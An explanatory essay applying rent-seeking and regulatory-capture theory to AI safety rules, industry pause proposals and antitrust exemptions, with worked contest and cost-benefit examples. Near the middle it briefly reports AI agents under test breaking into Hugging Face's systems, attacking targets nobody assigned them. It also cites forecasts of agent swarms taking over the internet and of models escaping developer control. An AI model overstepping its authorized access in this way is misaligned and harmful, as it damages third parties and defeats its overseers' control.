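# Limits of the rent-seeking analogy for AI safety regulation and AI races

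## The rent-seeking argument about AI rules and the AI race

Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep a protected income rather than to produce something of value. Economists have used the idea since the late 1960s, mostly to explain tariffs, licences and the lobbying around them. In the debate over artificial intelligence, critics of safety rules argue that the leading developers ask for regulation because it would shield them from competitors. The same theory can also describe the race to build the most powerful systems, as a contest in which the rivals use up much of the prize in trying to win it.

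Taxi licensing illustrates the terms used in this argument. Suppose a city issues only 100 licences, which keeps fares high enough for a licensed driver to make 40,000 a year. If the driver could make 30,000 in other work, the extra 10,000 is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep the driver in the trade. If the licence holders pay a lobbyist to stop the council from issuing more licences, that payment is rent-seeking. Taxis also give off fumes that people who never ride in them have to breathe. The fumes are an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Externalities are a standard reason for having rules. The council may have set the cap to reduce fumes or to please the licence holders. Public choice, the study of politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests as people do in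 markets, developed around such questions.

### The cost of chasing a rent

In the mid-twentieth century, economists measured the harm of a monopoly by the sales lost because of its higher price. They did not count the monopolist's extra profit as a loss, since it only moved money from customers to the firm. By that measure the harm was tiny. One estimate was 0.07 percent of US national product for 1929, and another was 0.01 percent for 1954.

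Gordon Tullock, an American professor of law and economics, argued in 1967 that the method for measuring the cost of monopoly left out the effort people put into getting the profit. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gave the example of a firm that could make its competitors vanish by spending $99 and would then earn a monopoly profit of $100. The firm would spend the $99, and its accounts would show a gain of $1. A statistician looking for the cost of monopoly would find almost no cost, although the firm had spent $99 on shutting rivals out.

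Theft, which the title of the 1967 paper lists alongside monopolies and tariffs, is the clearest case. The theft itself only transfers money from the victim to the thief. But as Hillman and Long (2017) stress in *Rent Seeking*, many would-be thieves spend time and resources on planning. This lowers total income before anyone knows which thief will succeed. Potential victims also spend money on protection. Lobbying for a tariff has the same structure, and the losers' wasted effort counts as much as the winner's.

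The term "rent-seeking" came seven years later, in Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. The paper described how firms competed for import licences in countries that required them. Firms built factory capacity they had no use for when officials handed out licences in proportion to capacity. Where officials decided case by case, firms paid for trips to the capital, gave bribes or hired the officials' relatives. Krueger added that this competition is one part of running a business, and that most people who engage in it do not see themselves as rent-seekers.

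Krueger estimated that rents of all sorts in India in 1964 were worth 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, with import licences making up about 70 percent of the total. For Turkey in 1968, she put import licences alone at about 15 percent of national product, extrapolating from a sample of roughly a tenth of imports. Both figures measure the value of the rents, not what people spent competing for them, though the 7.3 percent is often cited as if it measured that spending. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) notes that the value of the licences is only an upper bound on rent-seeking, but it attributes Krueger's 7.3 percent figure to Turkey instead of India. Krueger inferred only that, with rents that large and ways to compete for them, it would be surprising if nobody did.

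### A contest with three players

How much of a prize the competitors use up depends on the contest, and in 1980 Tullock supplied a model simple enough to work by hand. It is like a raffle in which nobody gets a refund. There are n players and a prize worth V. Player i spends x_i and wins with probability

x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly extra effort raises a player's chance of winning. At r = 1, the chances are proportional to spending, as with raffle tickets. When r is very large, whoever spends most is practically certain to win.

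Each player wants to maximise the chance of winning times V, minus the money spent. Write X for everyone's spending together. With r = 1, a player keeps spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when (X − x_i)V / X² = 1. If the players are all alike, X is n times what each one spends, and the condition reduces to

x = (n − 1)V / n²

When three players compete for a prize of 90, each spends 2 × 90 / 9 = 20. Together they spend 60, or two thirds of the prize, a share economists call rent dissipation. Each player has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 30 on average, and so gains 10 on average after spending 20. If all three spent 10, their chances would be the same and each would gain 20 on average. But they cannot keep spending that low without an agreement, because when two players spend 10 each, the third does best by spending about 22.

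The two-thirds figure changes with how decisive spending is, how many players compete and how equal they are. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoff to equal players at any level of decisiveness r, which implies that each spends r(n − 1)V / n² as long as r is no greater than n / (n − 1). In the example, total spending falls to 30 when r = 0.5 and rises to the full 90 when r = 1.5. Adding players also increases waste, and ten equal players with r = 1 would spend 81 in total. Inequality reduces spending. Two players who both value the prize at 90 spend 45 between them, but if one of them values it at only 30, the formula in Hillman and Long gives a total of 22.5. Hillman and Long also report that Tullock came to doubt that dissipation was usually complete, because observable lobbying looked small next to the rents on offer.

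### Capture, and the bootleggers and Baptists

Many of these rents exist because a government made a rule. The classic explanation for such rules is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry could ask for cash instead, but cash attracts newcomers who want a share. US oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

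Technical standards can shield an industry from competitors as well as licences can. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler compared the states and found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where trucks were less of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were better. We would also expect looser limits on better roads if legislators were worried about damage to the roads.

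Stigler also did not think that the biggest firms always benefit most from regulation. The smallest refineries received oil import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest received 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

This is now usually called regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and toward itself. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase is not Stigler's. Later economists have softened his thesis. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman restated it in less absolute terms, allowing that a rule may do good on balance and still hold back competition. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established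 firms can afford it far more easily than small ones.

Stigler's account does not explain how such rules win public acceptance. The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones. Sometimes they feared that the reviewing economists would get them removed. Yandle's 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because they remove legal competition for a day. The Baptists supply a public justification that the bootleggers could not, and the two groups need not speak to each other. Regulators are also content, since they have their own reasons to like simple rules. Yandle thought such campaigns succeed best when they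 address a genuine public concern, as alcohol was.

### Safety rules as a rent for incumbents

Four decades later, Yandle saw the same pattern in AI regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that an agency should license powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. Microsoft and Google soon supported regulation too. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, an article in *Reason*, Yandle granted that Altman's appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?") but also saw a potential bootlegger, since OpenAI would help set the standards that everyone else had to meet.

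The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has developed the argument more fully. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, while accepting that many of them are sincere, and established developers as the bootleggers. It argues that these incumbents want relief from competition, since the technical lead keeps changing hands among five or six companies and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. A rule with high compliance costs would ease that pressure because the costs weigh most on small firms and on firms that do not exist yet. Incumbents also have the opportunity to shape the rules, because legislators know little about the technology and depend on the industry's experts, while the founders of future companies have no lobbyist. The institute prefers private governance through insurers and voluntary standards bodies.

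Vice President JD Vance made the case more bluntly at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, one ought to ask whether the rule would benefit the people or the incumbent. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, discussed the remark from an investor's perspective and described the large AI companies as using regulation to keep out new competitors. Harrison also saw self-interest in the other camp, arguing that Meta favoured freely available models because they served its own products.

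That October David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic had been the only major developer to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from the leading ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a statement against "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies and said he agreed with Vance that policy should maximise the helpful uses of AI and minimise the harmful ones. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic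 in clash with Trump administration*).

In August 2026, after leaving the post, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei published a long defence of Anthropic that weekend, prompted by another investor's criticism on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and this time addressed the substance of the charge. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models. On this view, whether regulation leads to capture depends on what the regulation contains. Sacks warned in the exchange that followed that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers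 apply for their licences, with new models queuing for approval while China pressed ahead.

A month later, Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic shareholder and co-founder of the software company Palantir, made the same charge. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reports that he objected to people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", he said, in remarks that Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) quotes at more length. He also called safety "a real thing" and was proud of his investment, which would earn him part of any rent the rules created.

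### The race as a contest for a prize

Both uses of the theory apply to AI companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which would let them slow development down together. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to create a moat, a barrier to keep competitors out. To anyone who sees the race itself as the waste, the same request looks like an attempt to reduce that waste, as when the three raffle players try to agree on 10 each.

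Economists have long applied contest models beyond lobbying. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) lists research and development, rent-seeking, warfare and the labour market as settings where contests occur. The AI race seems to fit. Developers pay for chips, data centres and researchers, they do not get the money back if they lose, and more effort presumably raises the chance of finishing first. The prize would be the profits of a dominant product or, for a government, an advantage over rival states; Sacks has said the United States is in an AI race with China. Some people imagine a very large prize. The investor Gavin Baker claimed in August 2026 to have heard from people Baker trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Amodei does hold that AI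 tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing.

On this reading, the three players are developers. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning whether they all spend 20 or all spend 10, so the additional 30 does not change anyone's chance. The argument carries over from lobbying the premise that the additional effort produces nothing else of value. If that premise holds, limiting effort saves resources, and the policy advice is the reverse of what Vance and Sacks draw from the theory of capture. Hillman and Long report a result of this kind for contests in which the highest spender always wins. In such a contest, three equal players would on average spend the whole 90 between them. Under a ceiling of 10 each, all three would spend exactly 10, leaving 60 unspent.

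The same limit has to bind every developer in the race at once. In the raffle with r = 1, if only one of the three players is held to 10, the other two spend a little under 22 each, and the restrained player's chance of winning drops from one in three to less than one in five.

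## What incumbents' gains from a safety rule can and cannot show

A limit on everyone's effort would also make the leading developers richer, just as the three raffle players gain when they all spend less. Critics of AI safety rules treat gains of this kind as evidence against the rule. Written out, their argument runs:

1. The leading AI companies would gain from the rule.
2. They support it.
3. So the rule serves them and not the public.

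The second premise is often true. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation and made similar proposals, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The first premise is plausible too, since these companies already employ the lawyers and security staff that a rule would require.

The conclusion still does not follow unless the public loses whatever the companies gain. That holds for theft, or for a quota that only raises prices, but it need not hold for a rule that prevents harm to outsiders. Kahn draws a comparison with food safety rules, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to meet than family businesses do. Yet diners are better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

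### A break-even example

Suppose a safety rule costs society $15 billion a year in compliance work, delayed products and sales lost to higher prices. It also moves $10 billion a year from customers to established developers, who face less competition. The rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage.

If the rule cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it saves an average of 0.002 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion, a year, which is $5 billion more than it costs. If it cuts the chance by only 0.1 points, it saves $10 billion, which is $5 billion less than it costs. It breaks even at 0.15 points. The transfer does not affect this calculation, because customers lose what the developers gain. Someone who cares more about customers than about shareholders could count part of the transfer as a cost, and would then require a larger cut in risk.

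Tullock argued that spending to obtain a rent is itself a social cost. If developers spend the whole $10 billion on lobbying to get and keep the rule, that money counts as a cost rather than a transfer. This raises the rule's total cost to $25 billion a year and the break-even point to 0.25 points.

| Cut in yearly chance of disaster | Average saving | Net result if developers keep the $10bn | Net result if lobbying uses up the $10bn |
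|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $10bn | −$5bn | −$15bn |
| 0.2 points | $20bn | +$5bn | −$5bn |
| 0.3 points | $30bn | +$15bn | +$5bn |

Developers gain the same $10 billion from the rule in every row, so that figure cannot be used to work out which row applies. At 0.2 points, the rule passes only if lobbying uses up less than half of the transfer. Money that companies spend before a legislature votes is gone whichever way the vote goes, so the higher break-even point is most relevant earlier, when legislators decide whether to offer a $10 billion prize at all.

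### Imagined disasters

The weak point in the example is the $10 trillion damage figure, because anyone who wants a rule can assume a bigger disaster. If the damage is a thousand times larger, the break-even cut falls to 0.00015 percentage points, or about one chance in 670,000 a year, and nobody could check whether a rule achieves that. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

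James Broughel, the economist who wrote the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, recommends considering more than the cost-benefit sum in such cases. He thinks supporters of a rule should have to show with evidence that the problem exists and that their remedy would work. He accepts that strict rules can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also wants regulators to count the risks that a rule creates, since a pause, for example, might hold back careful developers and help malicious ones. If the rule in the example cuts the risk by 0.2 points but adds 0.05 points in this way, it only breaks even.

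This seems right as far as it goes, but demanding evidence cannot mean waiting for the disaster itself, so smaller incidents have to count as part of the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-in is good evidence that agents will attack targets nobody gave them. The forecast is the judgement of one person, who runs a company with a stake in the outcome. Neither gives a number as precise as 0.2 points, but together they are much stronger evidence than a mugger's promise.

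### Stricter tests of capture

Incumbents can gain from a regulator even when they have no influence over it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed this in *Protection without Capture* (2004), using a model that resembles drug approval. A regulator decides when to approve a new product as evidence about it accumulates. Approving a dangerous product would hurt the agency's reputation, but delay brings complaints from patients. Patients strongly demand the first drug for a disease, so the regulator approves it fairly soon. Once they have one treatment, they press less for the next, and its maker waits longer. The first company is therefore protected from competition for a time, which looks like a reward for lobbying even though the company has not lobbied in the model.

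*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and the historian David Moss, sets a stricter standard for the charge of capture. An accuser must say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move. The book also separates strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does net good but less than it could. Suppose lobbyists add pointless paperwork that accounts for $3 billion of the example rule's $15 billion cost. At 0.2 points, that would be weak capture, and the sensible response would be to remove the paperwork and keep the rule.

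Incumbents' gains from a rule do not show whether the public also benefits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of closed entry, protected existing airlines from competition. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the Board did not regulate, charged roughly half as much for similar distances. A different agency handled air safety, so it is hard to see what the public got in return for the closed market. After Congress began to remove the controls in 1978, fares fell and flying continued to get safer.

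DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, also stood to gain from regulation. It had long opposed limits but backed an international one in 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Limits would raise the price of the CFCs it could still sell and create a market for more expensive substitutes, which it was already developing. Yet the US Environmental Protection Agency put the protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at over $3.5 trillion. Even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still far exceed the cost. Congress later taxed CFCs, which took back part of the producers' windfall without giving up the protection.

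### What a gain does prove

A company's gain is a good reason to discount what it says about the need for a rule. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a rule is needed. A company that would profit from the rule might support it 90 percent of the time if it is needed and 80 percent of the time if it is not. Its support should raise our estimate only to 53 percent. A company that would lose money might support the rule 50 percent of the time if it is needed and 5 percent of the time if it is not. Its support should raise our estimate to 91 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a company's prospect of profit can make its support weak evidence for a rule without making it evidence against the rule.

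An incumbent's gain from a safety rule is also a reason to read the rule's clauses closely. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares capture to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could get through it. The comparison is useful because it directs attention to requirements that keep competitors out and add nothing to safety, without condemning drug approval as such. Secrecy can also keep competitors out, because a company cannot easily prepare for a test it has not seen. In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to settle how the government would deal with their most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports smaller developers' objections that the rules were not public.

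### How the premises fare on AI rules

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether leading developers want safety rules. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take steps to prevent catastrophe, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after its feedback led to changes. The blog concludes that opposition from three of the biggest companies proved the charge of regulatory capture "exactly wrong".

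That goes too far. The opposition is strong evidence that these three did not expect to profit from this bill. But a company can resist a state law while hoping for a federal one that it would help to write, and Altman had asked the Senate for federal licensing the year before. The opposition also does not show that the bill was good, because a company's position on a bill that affects its profits cannot settle whether the bill's benefits exceed its costs.

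Later laws tried to remove incumbents' gain by exempting smaller companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's framework for a federal law, published in June 2026, would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) lists only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as meeting those criteria.

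Thresholds like these answer much, but not all, of the argument about compliance costs, since incumbents pay those costs. The legal publication Lawfare notes that startups dispute that the revenue limits spare them. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A startup also has to plan for eventually exceeding the limits.

Thresholds also weaken a rule's protection, because revenue measures what a company can afford and is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. In his veto message on SB 1047, the governor objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Limits based on computing power track danger more closely, but Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reports that critics of an earlier federal limit, set at 10^26 operations, found it arbitrary.

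Many specialists worry more about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that shift duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers take up at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy. A charge of capture assumes some idea of the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to agree on one.

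*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for fewer rules. The count does not show how common capture is, which the researchers say they did not set out to measure. Their categories are also broader than Carpenter and Moss would allow. One covers breaches of copyright, privacy and labour law, but a company can break a law without having influenced it.

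Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) discusses the opposing worry, that powerful companies will use safety regulation to their own advantage. The two worries are compatible, because a company could want light duties for itself and a high barrier for everyone else. We therefore can't tell from a rule's strictness whether anyone has captured it.

### A safety pause or a cartel

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development across the whole field. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian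 states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction the same day.

Rivals who agree to limit their output are doing what a cartel does. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That could reassure nervous companies, but a cartel also lets its members hold back without losing ground to one another.

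Antitrust law makes it difficult for even well-meaning AI companies to cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter joint safety testing and information sharing that would clearly help. An agreed pause is legally riskier still, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. A judge who followed that ruling might be unable to weigh a lower chance of disaster against slower progress.

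This explains the interest in an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Another article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. By contrast, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The risk of an exemption depends heavily on its scope, because permission to agree on a slowdown would be far more useful to a cartel than permission to share test results.

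Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it would refuse whether it sincerely wanted a common limit or wanted a cartel. Smaller sacrifices are more informative. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Both steps involve some sacrifice, though much less than months of delay would.

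The terms of an agreement would be better evidence. A pause for safety can limit the training of models above a stated level of capability and leave companies free to compete on price with the models they have. If the agreement also covers prices, customers or ordinary products, safety is a poor explanation for it. Under a ceiling on capability, companies behind the leaders can catch up, which reduces the leaders' advantage. A limit on how fast each company may improve would freeze the current ranking, so the leaders should strongly prefer it. It would also help to know who can end the pause. If it lapses once independent evaluators confirm a specific safety result, companies cannot easily prolong it to protect their profits. In September none of these terms existed, and Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

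A month later, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. 陈 adds that the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model, and that no AI incident disclosed so far would have met the threshold. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals it had advocated since June.

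If Sacks is right, such a bill should burden Anthropic's competitors. 陈 partly agrees, arguing that companies already in the market can adapt at the lowest cost and that latecomers would face very high entry costs. But by 陈's own count, the underlying framework covers only five companies, so most latecomers would have no compliance costs until they had grown large. Hashim (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim thinks that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns, and that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this kind of capture.

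The draft would also override some state AI laws, so it should be compared with those laws rather than with no law. Suppose state laws already cut the yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster by 0.15 percentage points, and a federal law that replaces them cuts it by 0.1. Compared with no law, the federal law prevents $10 billion a year in expected damage. Compared with the state laws, it adds $5 billion a year in expected damage, so it would have to save at least that much in compliance costs to be worth having. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

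## Regulators' own interests

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture assume that companies pursue their own interests. Public choice theorists make the same assumption about the officials who would write and enforce safety rules. Officials may want bigger budgets, campaign donations or a career without scandals, and any of these motives can lead them to make rules that don't serve the public interest, even if no company has influenced those rules.

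### Budgets, threats and blame

Around 1970, economists usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013). William Niskanen's 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* assumed instead that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget. According to David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the agency gets that budget because it knows what its work costs and the legislature does not. The agency proposes the largest amount of work that the legislature would still find worth the price, and exaggerates the cost of doing less.

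Suppose an AI agency can audit models for $60,000 each. The first audit is worth $99,000 to the legislature, and each further audit is worth $2,000 less than the one before. A legislature that knew the cost would buy 20 audits, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million. The agency instead offers 40 for $2.4 million, which is what 40 are worth, and claims that 20 would cost $1.6 million. If the legislature accepts, the agency is twice as large as it should be, and the legislature loses the $400,000 net gain it would have made from buying 20 audits at cost.

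The evidence for this model is weak. If it were right, the amount of public services that governments buy would respond strongly to their price, but *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) found no support for this in existing research. Niskanen had already revised the model in 1975 to focus on the part of the budget that officials can spend as they like. adambrown.info's *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians* lists later work arguing that Congress does control its agencies. Officials probably do want bigger budgets, but they do not always get them.

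Legislators can profit even from rules that never take effect. Fred McChesney, an economist and lawyer, called this rent extraction in the 1987 article *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*. A politician threatens a costly rule, the companies that would bear the cost offer donations or other favours, and the politician drops the threat. If a bill would cost a developer $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of passing, the developer should be willing to pay up to $20 million to stop it, even if no legislator wanted it to pass.

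In one of McChesney's examples, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission in 1975 to start work on a rule for used-car dealers, and later gave itself the power to veto the Commission's rules. Dealers donated to many members, and in 1982 Congress vetoed the rule. Cases like this are hard to interpret, because a legislator who softens an AI bill after hearing from developers may be giving them relief in exchange for donations, or may have learned that the first draft was bad.

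Agencies that approve products are also tempted to be too cautious, as Milton Friedman argued in a 1973 *Newsweek* column about drugs. An official who approves a drug that kills people will be on the front page, but if the official rejects a drug that would have saved lives, the patients who die will never know. The head of the US Food and Drug Administration said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. People harmed by delay can counter this temptation if they are organised. In the late 1980s, protests by AIDS patients pushed the agency to move faster.

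With AI, blame could make officials too strict about some risks and too lax about others. Suppose a model would bring $100 million in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the official should approve it. But an official who counts all of the damage and only a tenth of the lost benefits will compare $20 million with $10 million and reject it. Now suppose another model would bring the same benefits but has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $10 billion. Because an official can't lose more than their job over either outcome, this one may fear the disaster no more than a $1 billion loss. The official will then compare $1 million with $10 million and approve the model.

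### The Frontier Model Division

Early versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the most advanced models. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a public-choice case against such a body that year in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. Ball assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the interests of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators will feel pressure from those groups.

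The new Division's staff would mostly file the safety certificates that developers send in, unless someone used AI in a serious attack. Even then, the FBI and the state's attorney general would handle much of the response. Staff who wanted to prove their worth would eventually look for risks to police, whether or not serious ones existed.

Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. Ball expects the largest general models to be the best teachers, so the Division would already be overseeing them. Legislators ask whether these models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The Division has no authority over such questions, but it has the expertise, and those legislators control its budget. So the staff re-examine the developer's safety certificate, and they can easily find fault with it because experts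 disagree about what counts as good safety practice. The Division sends a stern letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena and a lawsuit, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers. The draft would also have let the Division extend its own reach by changing the computing threshold at which the law covered modified versions of large models.

Any of the many steps in this chain could fail. Teachers' unions might lose the argument, or a judge might throw out the lawsuit. But Ball invites readers to substitute any other entrenched group, and if there are dozens of them, only one has to succeed.

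The forecast was never tested, because legislators removed the Division from the bill in August 2024 and the governor vetoed what remained. An idle agency looks less likely now than it did then, since the break-in at Hugging Face would have given the staff a real incident to investigate. Ball's position has also changed. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball recalled being only moderately opposed to the final version of SB 1047, and supported its successor, SB 53. One reason was that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, made Ball expect faster progress.

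### The alternatives to a flawed regulator

Even if Ball is right about how such an agency would behave, we still have to compare it with what would happen otherwise. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Peter Salib (2025) replies to Ball and other critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Salib accepts many of their criticisms but thinks they would apply to almost any law, since all laws contain vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. Both bills covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards, and barred private lawsuits. Someone who rejects the bills should describe a better law and explain why a legislature would pass it. Salib expected that if such bills failed, legislatures would pass a worse law or none.

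That looks too pessimistic for SB 1047. California passed SB 53 a year after the veto. Ball thinks the delay did little harm because no catastrophe occurred that the earlier bill would have prevented, but the absence of one was partly luck.

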